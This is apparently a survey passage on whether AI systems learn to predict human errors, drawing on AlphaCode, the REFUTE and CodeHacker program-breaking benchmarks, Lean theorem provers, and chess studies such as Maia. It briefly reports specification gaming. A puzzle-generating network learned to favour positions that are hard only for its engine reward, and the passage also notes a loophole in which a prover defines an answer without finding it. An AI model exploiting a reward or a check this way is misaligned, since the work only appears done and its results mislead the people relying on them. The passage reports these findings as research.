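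Li and colleagues trained AlphaCode on incorrect submissions as well as correct ones. A line above each problem stated whether the submission that followed was correct, and they also trained the model to classify submissions as correct or incorrect. When they used AlphaCode to solve new problems, they always set this line to ask for a correct solution. But a model that learns to continue programs labelled incorrect also learns which wrong programs people write. If someone had changed the label to incorrect, AlphaCode might well have produced typical human errors.

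The dataset's tests were initially much weaker than those on Codeforces, partly because the site doesn't show long tests in full. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues looked for false positives, which are incorrect programs that pass every available test. They took 50 problems that one of their models appeared to have solved and checked one of its programs for each by hand. With about 12 tests per problem, 62% of these programs were false positives.

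They then created more tests by making random changes to existing inputs, such as adding one to a number or swapping characters. They kept a changed input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They also removed evaluation problems that still had too few tests. With about 204 tests per problem, the false-positive rate was 4%, or two programs in 50.

Random changes to test inputs, helped somewhat by the removal of poorly tested problems, eliminated most false positives without anyone predicting a human mistake. The changes were less effective against slow programs. The share of accepted programs that were either wrong or too slow fell only from 88% to 46%, probably because small changes to a short input don't make it much longer.

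Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to write test inputs from a problem's description, so they could group candidate programs by their behaviour. Its training data mixed the setters' tests with the randomly changed ones, which would have diluted any record of the mistakes the setters expected.

### Solving problems and breaking programs

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models that solve contest problems well can also recognise bad solutions. It uses REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 wrong programs, each written for a different Codeforces problem. A model receives the problem and the wrong program, and has to write a script that generates an input. The model succeeds if the input follows the problem's rules and the wrong program's output differs from that of a correct one.

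Sinha and colleagues chose programs that were hard to break. They gave priority to submissions that other contestants had hacked and then to those that had passed many tests before failing. They also removed 58 submissions that a generator of random tests could break without seeing the code. With a single prompt and no worked examples, four of the models they tested had these results:

| Model | Problems solved (estimated) | Wrong programs broken |
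|---|---:|---:|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% |

The solving rates are estimates. Codeforces gives every problem a difficulty rating $p$, and a model can have a rating $r$ on the same scale. The standard formula puts the model's chance of solving the problem at

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(p-r)/400}},$$

which is one half when the ratings are equal and one in eleven when the problem is rated 400 points higher. Sinha and colleagues averaged this over the problems in the benchmark.

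The gap between 48.7% and 8.6% overstates the difference between skill at solving problems and skill at breaking programs, because the programs were chosen for being hard to break, while only the easiest problems were excluded. Comparing the models with each other is more informative. Compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini has more than seven times the solving rate but broke less than twice as many programs.

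When Sinha and colleagues also gave o3-mini a correct program, its success rate was still only 9.3%, so not knowing the right answer was apparently not the main obstacle. DeepSeek-V3 could instead write a generator of random inputs and search for one on which the wrong and correct programs disagreed. It broke 15.1% of the programs, more than any model did with the other methods. Such a search doesn't require reasoning about the person who wrote the code, though it may require some understanding of the code itself.

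More recent models have broken a much larger share of programs on a different test. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model runs the target program, looks for weaknesses and revises its attack after failed attempts. The targets were submissions that had passed an existing dataset's tests but failed the official ones. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.83% of them, GPT-5-Mini 51.40% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 35.65%.

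We can't tell from these figures how much models have improved since REFUTE, because Shi and colleagues also count a hack as successful if the program crashes or runs too long, while REFUTE includes only programs that give wrong answers and excludes those that failed random tests.

Their results do show that models with nearly equal solving skill can differ greatly at finding errors. On the original tests, GPT-5-Mini solved 78.4% of problems and Gemini 3.0 Flash 78.6%, but GPT-5-Mini's hacking rate was almost 16 percentage points higher. Turning off DeepSeek V3.2's step-by-step reasoning reduced its solving rate from 83.3% to 61.9% and its hacking rate from 64.83% to 23.76%. Better reasoning seems to help with both tasks, but much more with hacking.

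One part of CodeHacker targets programs that compare texts by computing a number, or hash, from each. It constructs two different texts with the same hash, so the program treats them as identical. Only about 0.4% of the submissions were vulnerable to this attack, but it broke every one of those. The attack relies on programmers fixing the constants in their hash function in advance, but it works entirely by arithmetic.

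REFUTE and CodeHacker both give the model an incorrect program, so a model could score perfectly on both without knowing which errors are common. Neither benchmark measures the ability to predict a mistake before any contestant has made it, which a setter needs to write the greedy coin program.

### What the code leaves out

Archives of wrong submissions contain regularities that an error model could use. Zhang and colleagues built Clef, a tool that learns how programmers correct their own submissions and applies similar corrections to other people's programs for the same problem. On six Codeforces problems, it repaired 42.1% of the incorrect submissions. When the programmer had never found a correct solution, it still succeeded 34.1% of the time. Clef could hardly have done this if each person's mistakes were unique.

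However, the code seldom shows why somebody made a mistake. One contestant might submit the greedy coin program because they believe the method always works, and another because they know it can fail but hope the tests are weak. Both submissions would look the same in the archive. A later correction can provide a clue, but in the problems that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, programmers never fully corrected 52.2% of the incorrect submissions.

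Some wrong programs don't contain an honest mistake. While assembling REFUTE, Sinha and colleagues found 21 submissions, 6% of those remaining at that stage, with extra code that produced a wrong answer only if a particular, unlikely number appeared in the input. They suspect that the programmers planted this code as bait for hackers, and they removed the submissions from the benchmark. A dataset that labels submissions only as correct or incorrect would count them as human errors.

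## What reaches a prover in training, and what its reward makes it learn

AlphaCode's developers trained it on millions of wrong programs. Developers of theorem provers have little comparable data, because mathematicians usually publish the finished proof and throw away the failed attempts. How much of a problem's trap reaches a prover depends on the form of the problem it is given.

### The tile problem in five forms

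The tile problem from the 2025 olympiad is a good test case because putting all the holes on the diagonal gives a very tempting wrong answer, 4048. The right answer is 2112.

The original wording includes neither number. A reader can get 4048 by trying small grids and extending the pattern, but can't tell from the wording that many people do this.

A formal statement can supply the answer. The Lean version by lean-tom, in *Imo2025P6*, first defines a valid arrangement of tiles. It then defines `IsMinMatildaCount n m` as a pair of claims: every valid arrangement on an $n$ by $n$ grid has at least $m$ tiles, and some valid arrangement has exactly $m$. With the answer filled in, the theorem would be

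```lean
theorem imo2025_p6 : IsMinMatildaCount 2025 2112 := sorry
```

where `sorry` marks the place of the missing proof. Many collections supply answers in this way. Google's *The formal-imo benchmark* does so for olympiad problems, and *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* (2025) describes it as the usual practice in benchmarks. The contestant's task of finding the number is gone. As *Lean-GAP* (2026) points out about algebra exercises, such a statement tests only whether a model can verify an answer.

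In this version, 4048 is one of about four million wrong answers that make the first claim false and the second true when they replace 2112, and only people single it out. The second claim is true of 4048 because the diagonal arrangement has exactly that many tiles. But it is also true of every whole number from 2112 to 4,098,600, the number of covered squares, because one can start with the best arrangement and keep cutting tiles in two until only single squares are left.

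The file on lean-tom's page leaves the answer open:

```lean
abbrev solution_value : ℕ := sorry

theorem imo2025_p6 : IsMinMatildaCount 2025 solution_value := sorry
```

A system now has to supply both the answer and the proof, and it may well try 4048 along the way. Myers, in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, calls this "standard mode" and the version that includes the answer "easy mode". Myers, who chaired the committee that selected problems for the 2024 olympiad, recommends standard mode, although it has a loophole. A system can define the answer as "the smallest number of tiles that works" and prove the theorem without finding the number. Myers relies on a human reviewer to reject such answers, while *Lean-GAP* describes a script that checks them.

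Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Sage*, discuss another way to avoid giving the answer, which is to ask for a proof that some number with the required property exists. For the tile problem this would be far too easy. Any non-empty set of whole numbers has a smallest member, so a single valid arrangement is enough to show that a minimum exists. The diagonal arrangement that misleads contestants would be a correct step in this proof.

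Written solutions can preserve much more. Low's account of the tile problem records the false start with the diagonal, so a reader can learn about the mistake without rediscovering it. The account doesn't show how common the mistake is. Polished solutions often leave out false starts like this.

Only an archive of contestants' attempts would show how many people answered 4048 and what the others wrote. Programming contests have such archives, but the olympiad's published results give only scores.

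### What translation removes and adds

Translation into Lean removes Matilda and the snail, along with any misleading suggestion in their story. Myers also advises deleting all comments before an AI system sees the file. Kripner and Straka's prover, NanoProof, stores the proofs it finds for use in training. When the software draws one of these proofs, it may randomly rename the hypotheses and shuffle their order, so the prover can't rely on their original names or order.

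A theorem's name can give a little information about its difficulty. In Google's benchmark, the names include the year and the problem's position on the exam paper, and problems 3 and 6 are usually the hardest. A prover that reads the whole file could learn to expect a long proof from the name alone. NanoProof doesn't see the name, because it receives only the current goals and their hypotheses.

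A mathematical red herring can reach the prover intact, because the formal statement keeps the problem's numbers and mathematical conditions. When Myers states the snail problem as a challenge, he keeps 2022, 2023 and 2024, although his own formal solution works for any number $N$ of monsters. If a problem asks for an answer in terms of given data, his conventions also keep every hypothesis about the data, including any that are unnecessary.

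Translation also adds traps that no contest setter planned, through mistakes by whoever writes the Lean statement. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula that is correct on paper can become false if somebody chooses the wrong type of number. Myers mentions an AI attempt at a 2001 olympiad problem that ran into a faulty statement of this kind. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) found several more faults when their system produced short disproofs of supposedly open problems, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis.

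Answers can also leak when the translator is a language model. Hirtz and colleagues tested systems that translate a problem without seeing its solution. When a model translated in a single stage, 70.9% of the statements contained an answer it had guessed. A staged system with checks on meaning reduced this to 2.7%. The 70.9% figure doesn't separate right guesses from wrong ones, but if a model guesses as people do, some of the statements will contain the tempting wrong answer.

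Suppose a translator writes 4048 into the tile problem. The prover can't prove the result, but it can disprove it without solving the original problem. It can put the four-by-four arrangement with five tiles in one corner of the grid, use one long tile to its right and one below it, and continue along the diagonal in the remaining 2021 by 2021 grid. That takes

$$5+2+(2\cdot 2021-2)=4047$$

tiles, one fewer than the supposed minimum. If the translator had guessed 5000, which hardly anyone would, the diagonal arrangement itself would be a disproof. A prover that gets credit for disproofs is rewarded in both cases, and nobody tells it which of the two numbers people find tempting. Still, a pool full of a language model's guesses would contain many more answers like 4048 than like 5000. A prover that became good at telling which statements in the pool are false could pick up a rough idea of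 what a plausible wrong answer looks like.

### How developers trained the provers

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the training of AlphaProof, the prover of Hubert and colleagues. The training began with a pretrained language model. According to the blog Lemmata, which draws on a talk by Hubert, the developers then trained it on Lean's main library of human proofs. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million informal problems into Lean. Nature's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives a count of 80 million formal statements. If both figures describe the same collection, there were about 80 formal statements for each original problem. Many were presumably unfaithful to the originals, but a prover can still practise on them.

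AlphaProof tried to disprove these statements as well as prove them. Disproving matters when nobody can guarantee that the statements are true. It is also useful for open questions, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research problems, states such questions directly so that a system can prove or disprove them.

During the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof continued the same training on its own variations of the contest problems. Rute (2024) reports from a podcast with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli that a variation might restrict a problem to even numbers, to rational numbers or to numbers below some limit. Such variations can change a trap completely. On a 2024 by 2024 grid, the minimum number of tiles is 2111, and the side length is no longer the perfect square that made the original arrangement neat. If the grid has at most three rows, the diagonal answer is correct, so a prover that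 practises on this variation is rewarded for proving an answer that would be wrong on the full problem.

AlphaProof also had to find answers at the olympiad. The developers translated the problems by hand, and Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, confirmed that the Lean statements left the answer blank. Lemmata reports that Gemini proposed about a hundred candidates for each such problem and that the prover tried to prove or disprove each one. A guess like 4048 would therefore come from a general language model trained on human text, and the prover would have to eliminate it.

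NanoProof is a much smaller system that follows the same plan. Kripner and Straka train it first on general mathematical text and then on human proofs, including 92,927 proof trees they extracted from Lean's main library. NanoProof then practises on machine-translated problems. Few traces of its own wrong turns remain in the proofs it learns from, because the software discards steps that Lean rejects and steps that lead back to an earlier goal. The software also tries to delete redundant steps from finished proofs, and in one representative run it shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one step.

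The strongest recent results come from general-purpose language models rather than specialised provers. Moalla and colleagues put such models in a simple loop, in which a model edits a Lean file, reads the error messages and tries again. After a rejected attempt, the model summarises its progress and the lessons from its own failures on that problem, then continues. With GPT-5.5, the loop solved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an undergraduate competition, and with GPT-5.6 Sol it solved all six problems of the 2026 olympiad.

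### Geometry without contest problems

AlphaGeometry, DeepMind's system for olympiad geometry, shows how far a system can get without training on contest problems. It combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that applies rules of deduction. To make synthetic training data, a program can draw a random diagram, deduce what follows from it and keep the conclusions with their proofs. It produces these theorems without a setter to choose them or students to attempt them.

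Google DeepMind reports that the first version of AlphaGeometry could solve 53% of the olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years. For AlphaGeometry 2, the developers trained the language model from scratch on about ten times as much synthetic data, and the figure rose to 83%. A faster symbolic engine and a better search also contributed to the gain. At the 2024 olympiad, the system solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language.

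This is good evidence that a system can become very strong in one subject without a record of human mistakes. But olympiad geometry is a favourable subject. Lemmata describes it as a constrained domain of points, lines, angles and circles, where the difficulty is adding the right elements to the picture. Many of its problems ask for a proof of a stated fact, so they have no tempting wrong answer. AlphaGeometry's success is weaker evidence about problems like the snail or the tiles, and AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems in 2024.

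### What the reward cannot teach

If the share of people who take a problem's dead end fell from 70% to 10%, but the formal statement, the checker and the prover stayed the same, the prover's reward for any given proof would not change. In NanoProof, for instance, the reward is $-d$, where $d$ is the depth of the proof tree, or the number of steps along its longest branch. That depth doesn't depend on how many people would have failed to find the proof.

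Reinforcement learning adjusts the numbers $\theta$ that make up the network so as to increase the average reward

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the collection of statements, $\pi_\theta$ is the prover's way of choosing a proof attempt $y$ for a statement $x$, and $R$ is the reward. The formula does not include the share of people who take the dead end. If the prover were trained once in the world where 70% take it and once in the world where 10% do, with the same starting network, collection and random choices, the two finished networks would be identical, so examining the prover could not reveal which world it came from.

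Practice teaches the prover about its own difficulties. NanoProof, for instance, learns to predict how many more steps a goal will need. If the prover at first takes a dead end most of the time, training will push it away from that approach. People may make the same mistake, but the reward would have the same effect if no one ever had.

The faulty translations are an exception because these human errors change the statement itself, while a contestant's mistake leaves the statement and its proofs as they were. If careless use of subtraction has made many statements in the pool false for small numbers, a prover that tests zero early will find quick disproofs and collect more reward. It has then learned something useful about the mistakes of people who write Lean, even if it has only picked up the habit of trying zero first.

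The argument holds only for a fixed collection $D$ and a fixed starting network. Human error can still influence which problems are in $D$, or what the network has learned before reinforcement learning begins.

### Reading mistakes off the choice of problems

Suppose setters have a pool of 2,000 draft problems. Half contain trap A, perhaps a pattern in the small cases that later breaks down, and half contain trap B, perhaps a useless condition. The setters keep 80% of the problems with trap A because they expect it to catch many people, and only 20% of those with trap B. The published collection then has 800 problems with trap A and 200 with trap B, so a prover trained on it will get four times as much practice with trap A as with trap B.

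This is a real trace of what the setters believe about people, but it is very hard to read. The ratio in the collection depends on the ratio in the pool and on the shares $k_A$ and $k_B$ that the setters keep:

$$\frac{A_{\text{collection}}}{B_{\text{collection}}}=\frac{A_{\text{pool}}}{B_{\text{pool}}}\times\frac{k_A}{k_B}.$$

Someone who sees only the collection knows the left side, which is 4. Very different histories produce the same number:

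| Trap A's share of the pool | Setters keep of A | Setters keep of B | Collection |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 80 to 20 |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 80 to 20 |
| 94% | 20% | 80% | 80 to 20 |

In the second row, the setters ignore the type of trap, and trap A is common only because it arises more often in mathematics. In the third, they avoid trap A. We would need to see the unselected pool to choose between these explanations.

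Even the pool would not be enough without knowing why the setters kept what they did. They might prefer trap A because the solutions are prettier or easier to mark. A setter who wants to separate strong students from weak ones has reason to reject both a trap that catches nobody and one that catches everybody, so a trap with a low share could be either kind. Setters can also be wrong about which mistakes people will make, as the coordinators were when they didn't allow for the mistake $f(2)=8$ in their marking scheme.

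Translation distorts the split further. If 90% of the problems with trap A are translated into Lean but only 45% of those with trap B, the 800 and 200 become 720 and 90, a ratio of eight to one. Such differences are quite likely. According to Lemmata, the AlphaProof team needed more than a day to state the snail problem in Lean, because strategies are awkward to formalise. The prover's software then favours some problems over others based on the prover's past results, which changes the ratio again.

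Part of the pool does exist in Lean. Myers formalised all the non-geometry problems on the 2024 olympiad's shortlist, so one could compare those the jury chose with those it rejected. However, the shortlist is itself a selection, and a prover gets no reward for making the comparison. A general language model is better placed to interpret the comparison because it may have read setters' accounts of how they choose traps, such as Khovanova's advice on wrong options. But a model that has read those accounts hardly needs the comparison to learn about human mistakes.

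### What the network knew before

The argument about reward leaves mostly open whether a prover that starts as a general language model has a model of human errors. Its pretraining text can include teachers' warnings, forum posts by people who got a problem wrong and accounts like Low's. The prover may therefore already have an error model before reinforcement learning on proofs begins, and nothing in the reward specifically requires the network to forget it. The results of Moalla and colleagues make this objection much more important than it was when specialised provers led the field.

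Outsiders usually can't check what that text contained. Kripner and Straka complain that several open provers were built from a language model whose training corpus is undisclosed, so nobody can rule out that it included the benchmark problems. For the same reason, nobody can count the descriptions of human errors in it. Kripner and Straka have released NanoProof's training data, but NanoProof proves only 50.8% of the benchmark's test problems within 16 attempts per problem, while Seed-Prover solved nearly all of them. Even NanoProof begins with mathematical text written by people, and a system of the kind Hubinger imagined would need a much stricter filter.

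Human proofs can also teach a prover human mistakes. Finished proofs contain no dead ends, but a collection of thousands still shows which steps people prefer. Suppose people usually try induction on problems that look a certain way, and it usually works. A network trained to imitate their proofs will also try induction on the unusual problem where it fails, making the same mistake a person would. Reinforcement learning discourages this habit on problems the prover practises, but the habit may remain on problems unlike those. Kripner and Straka also keep mixing human proofs into the training to make it more stable.

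AlphaProof's solution to Problem 2 of the 2024 olympiad gives some idea of how much of the human habit survives. In the discussion that Wieser started, the mathematician Floris van Doorn noted that it opens with an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2, then proves everything in the base case, leaving nothing to prove in the induction step. Kim Morrison thought the strange code showed that the system had learned more by playing against Lean than by reading human proofs. Yet Lemmata finds the underlying idea more or less matches the nicest of the official solutions. The proof of Problem 6, by contrast, works through a very long list of cases and resembles no human solution that Lemmata had seen. Training had clearly removed the human style of writing, but it may not have removed human preferences about what to try first, and two successful proofs can't show which mistakes the prover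 tended to make along the way.

### Setters' conventions as a clue

By convention, contest problems usually have neat answers, rarely need advanced theory, and include few unnecessary hypotheses. If nearly every statement in the collection needs all its hypotheses, a prover that next tries a hypothesis it hasn't used will find proofs sooner and earn more reward. The reward can teach this habit because the setters' choices have shaped the statements.

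Such a habit is knowledge about setters, and a prover could have it without knowing anything about solvers. It could also make the prover fall for the same red herrings as an experienced contestant, who expects every condition to matter for the same reason. The prover and the contestant would then make similar mistakes without either having a model of the other. Machine-made variations probably weaken the habit, because restricting a problem to even numbers often adds a condition the proof doesn't need, and changing a carefully chosen number usually spoils a neat answer.

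Lemmata asked OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a language model from 2025, for 300 likely answers to the snail problem, and the list didn't include 3. Random guessing would usually miss 3 too, since 300 different numbers picked from 1 to 2023 would include it only about 15% of the time. But the model was supposed to list the likeliest answers, and a small number like 3 is an obvious candidate unless one assumes that the answer grows with the board, as David's group of experienced solvers did. The model may have picked up that assumption from human reasoning, from the many contest problems whose answer does depend on the year, or from its own analysis of small boards. One prompt to one model can't show which explanation is right.

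A better experiment would use problems that a prover can already solve in Lean and add a true but useless hypothesis to each. If the prover has learned that setters include conditions for a reason, it should waste more steps on the added hypothesis than a prover trained only on random synthetic theorems. Testing whether it has also learned what misleads human solvers would require a second set of useless hypotheses that are equally awkward to handle in Lean but are known to mislead people at very different rates.

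## Chess: predicting human errors with and without human data

Chess already has what such an experiment needs: programs that became very strong without human examples, and records of millions of human mistakes. Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, learns by playing against itself. Its reward depends only on who wins, so human mistakes play no part in it, as with a prover's reward. Researchers can test how well such a program predicts people's mistakes, then train a similar network on human games and measure the difference.

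Predicting human errors in chess can mean predicting the positions in which a player is likely to make a mistake, or predicting which move a player of a given strength will choose, including which wrong move. A teacher makes the first kind of prediction by expecting half the class to miss the bat-and-ball question, and the second by also expecting those students to write "ten cents".

### Counting the ways to go wrong

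Measuring mistakes requires knowing the right moves. Chess programs, or engines, play far better than any person, but in most positions even they can't guarantee that a move is best. Tablebases are more reliable, but cover only positions with few pieces. They label every position with up to six pieces as a win, a draw or a loss, assuming that both sides play perfectly. A program builds a tablebase from the rules of chess, without any human games, by starting from positions where the game is over and working backwards.

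Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used such a table to define a blunder as a move that worsens the label for the player who makes it. Turning a win into a draw is a blunder, but choosing a slower win is not. They searched about 200 million amateur games from an online chess server and about a million tournament games between top players. After excluding positions that were already lost, where a blunder is impossible, they had 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players. They concentrated on amateur games in which each side had three minutes for all its moves.

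Their main measure of difficulty is very simple. If a position has $n$ legal moves and $b$ of them are blunders, its blunder potential is

$$\beta=\frac{b}{n},$$

which is the chance that a player who moves at random will blunder. People do much better than random, but their blunder rate rises steadily with $\beta$. Anderson and colleagues found that a rough model fits the curve quite well. In this model, a player is $c$ times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder, so the blunder rate is

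$$\frac{b}{c\,(n-b)+b}.$$

The best fit is $c\approx 15$ for the amateurs and $c\approx 100$ for the top players. Suppose a position has 20 legal moves, of which 18 throw away the win. A player choosing moves at random would blunder 90% of the time. The model gives a blunder rate of $18/(15\cdot 2+18)$, or about 38%, for the amateurs and $18/(100\cdot 2+18)$, or about 8%, for the top players.

Skill affects how often players blunder, but the position matters more than most chess players would expect. Among amateurs rated from 1200 to 1800, even the lowest-rated players blundered less often at any given blunder potential than the highest-rated did when the potential was 0.2 higher. Chess ratings work like the Codeforces ratings described earlier, so a player rated 600 points above an opponent would score about 97% of the available points against them. Top players rated 2700 blundered more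 often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did in positions with a potential of 0.3.

Anderson and colleagues then tested how well each kind of information predicts whether a player will blunder on the next move. They used 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Time left on the clock | 53% |
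| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| All measures of difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |

The additional measures of difficulty count how many of the opponent's possible replies would also be blunders. A blunder that is hard to punish should also be hard to recognise. This held in positions with only one sound move, but the effect was reversed in positions with only one blunder. Anderson and colleagues leave the reason for the reversal open.

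They fitted these predictors to recorded human blunders, but they needed that data for little more than choosing the cut-off above which to predict a blunder. Since the blunder rate rises steadily with $\beta$, the tablebase alone is enough to rank the positions from safest to most dangerous.

Chess players did worse than the predictor at a version of this task. In an online quiz, 720 people saw pairs of positions, with the players' ratings and remaining time, and had to pick the one in which White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the predictor, even though they could use everything they knew about chess and chess players and the predictor relied almost entirely on one ratio. Problem setters can also misjudge what contestants will find hard.

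These results change what the bat-and-ball example suggested about dead ends. A tablebase identifies every wrong move in the positions it covers, and the proportion of wrong moves in a position predicts fairly well how often people make one. A system could therefore have the information for a partial model of human error without any human data, although it would still need some reason to connect that proportion with human mistakes.

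Some patterns in human error can't be found from the tablebase alone. In several of the most common positions, which Anderson and colleagues call skill-anomalous, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The players had a forced win and risked at worst a draw, so they had no strategic reason to give it up. Good students supposedly got the tetrahedron problem wrong more often than weak ones, but here the similar pattern is documented in the records. Blunder potential can't identify these positions because it doesn't depend on who is playing.

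The weak result for ratings is also partly due to mixing positions of different difficulty. When Anderson and colleagues looked at 25 common positions one at a time, which held difficulty constant, the player's rating predicted blunders with 62% accuracy.

### A score for surprising moves

Blunder potential counts every wrong move equally, however tempting, and doesn't account for how the right move looks to a player. Appearance matters a great deal to setters of chess puzzles, whose favourite solutions look bad at first, such as a move that gives away a valuable piece for no obvious gain.

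Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, trained a network to produce puzzles of this kind, which required a reward for surprise that a computer could calculate. They treated an engine's shallow search as a stand-in for a player's first impression and a deep search as a stand-in for the truth. The main ingredient is the critical depth, which is how far ahead Stockfish, a leading engine, has to search before it first finds the move it finally settles on. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, restate the score as

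$$r=0.8\cdot\frac{d}{50}-0.1\cdot\frac{v}{9},$$

where $d$ is the critical depth, at most 50, and $v$ is the value of any piece that the move captures, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen. A position counts as counter-intuitive if $r$ is greater than 0.1.

Suppose Stockfish first finds the winning move at depth 12. If the move captures nothing, the score is $r=0.8\cdot 12/50=0.192$, and the position passes. If the move captures a queen, the score falls by 0.1 to 0.092, and the position fails. The second term reflects the belief that people rarely overlook the chance to take a queen.

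The score comes from engine search, but people influenced its design. Feng and colleagues chose the weights 0.8 and 0.1 using 84 positions that they had sorted by hand into counter-intuitive and ordinary, many of them from chess books. They then checked how well the score ranked 41 other positions. It got 0.74 on a scale where a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets a little over one half. Critical depth alone also got 0.74, so the penalty for captures added almost nothing. These results probably overstate the score's performance a little, because they picked this version for how well it did on those same 41 positions.

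Puzzle ratings provide a larger test, based on what people did instead of what they found surprising. Lichess, a free chess website, treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the solver and the puzzle, so a puzzle that strong solvers fail gets a high rating. Across about 36,000 puzzles, the score had a correlation of 0.34 with this rating, so a straight-line fit would explain about 12% of the variation in difficulty. A simpler version did slightly better, at 0.37. It mostly penalised captures, checks and positions in which the solver's king was already in check. People seem to find quiet moves hard, and a program can identify a quiet move with very little search.

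Feng and colleagues also asked eight strong players to rate 40 puzzles, ten from each of four sources, on a scale from 0 to 3. The average ratings for counter-intuitiveness were 1.70 for puzzles from Lichess, 1.98 for the network's own puzzles, 2.05 for puzzles from chess books and 2.12 for generated puzzles that experienced players had picked by hand. The last three are too close to rank, given only ten puzzles per source and a spread of about 0.2 in each average. All 40 puzzles had already passed the test for counter-intuitiveness, so the ratings can't show whether the score separates surprising positions from ordinary ones. They suggest that a network rewarded by an engine can produce puzzles that experts find more surprising than typical Lichess puzzles.

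Training raised the share of generated positions that had a single solution and met the score requirement from 0.22% to 2.5%. Some of the generated positions were harder for an engine than for a person because the losing side could give a series of pointless checks. The checks delay the end and push the solution beyond the reach of a shallow search, but a person can easily see through them. The reward favored positions that were hard for Stockfish, so the network learned to produce them.

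### Which move a person will play

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and Anderson (2020) tested how often chess engines choose the same move as a human player. They sorted Lichess games between players of similar strength into nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900, with roughly 500,000 positions in each. They excluded the opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left.

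"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior: Chess as a Model System" compared three families of programs. Stockfish at the time combined search with rules written by human experts. Leela had learned by playing against itself. Maia, the system introduced in the paper, uses a network like Leela's but learns from human games, with a separate version for each rating band trained on 12 million games.

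| Program | Human moves matched | Players it predicts best |
|---|---:|---|
| Stockfish, at various search depths | 33–41% | the strongest band, at every depth |
| Leela | up to 46% | depends on the version, with little variation between bands |
| Maia | 46–53% | players in or near the band it learned from |

Maia's worst result, when the version trained on the strongest band predicted players in the weakest, equalled Leela's best.

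Chess websites imitate weak players by limiting how far ahead an engine searches. The weakened engines lose more games but don't make the moves that weak players make. Even for fairly weak players, the strongest version of Stockfish predicted moves most accurately. One of the stronger versions of Leela saved during its training matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. A program that improves by self-play evidently doesn't go through the same stages as people.

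Shallow search may also be a poor model of a person's first impression. Stockfish looking one move ahead matched at most 39% of human moves, compared with 41% for the deepest version tested. Shallow search may still help identify positions where first impressions mislead, but it often gets the impression wrong.

Maia uses its network, without search, to predict the move that a player in its rating band is most likely to make. Adding search lowered its accuracy by five to ten percentage points. Although working out the consequences of a move helps a program play better, it makes the program worse at predicting players who didn't work them out.

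Maia's lead over the best version of Leela was only about seven points, partly because players and engines often agree. Many positions have one obviously good move, such as recapturing a piece. No predictor could match every move either, since two players with the same rating often choose differently in the same position. The comparison also includes good moves, which matter less here than mistakes. An engine picks the move it rates highest, so it can match a human mistake only if it overrates the same move. All the programs were less accurate when the human move was worse, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Maia was almost always ahead of Leela, even for large blunders.

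The greatest gain from human data is that Maia can predict moves at different skill levels. One version predicts what a player rated 1100 will do, and another does the same for a player rated 1900. Leela and Stockfish offer no comparable way to predict moves by rating.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained networks to predict where people blunder in ordinary positions, for which no tablebase exists. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points, according to Stockfish. On a test set with equal numbers of blunders and other moves, the best network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone. Adding the players' ratings, the clock and Stockfish's evaluation of the position raised this to 71.7%. These figures aren't comparable with the 75% from the endgame study, because the positions and the definition of a blunder differ.

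Groups were easier to predict than individuals. For positions that had occurred more than ten times, a network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether over a tenth of the players had blundered. This is closer to the task of a problem setter, who wants to know how many contestants will fall for a trap, not which ones.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used Maia's move predictions to forecast blunders, but the specialised networks did far better. Perfect move predictions would also give the chance of a blunder, since one could add up the probabilities of all the bad moves, but a program can be good at predicting the most likely move and still misjudge the chance of a mistake.

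Later systems have improved on Maia. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate versions with one network. It takes both players' ratings as input, in eleven categories, so one can hold a position fixed and change only the player's level (*Playing Dumb*, 2026). *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, which learned from 91 million human games. Allie matched 55.7% of human moves on 884,049 positions, compared with 51.6% for the most suitable version of Maia. Its predictions of how long people think about a move have a correlation of 0.70 with the actual times. *Chessformer* (2026) describes Maia-3, which *Matilda* (2026) calls the most accurate predictor of human moves so far.

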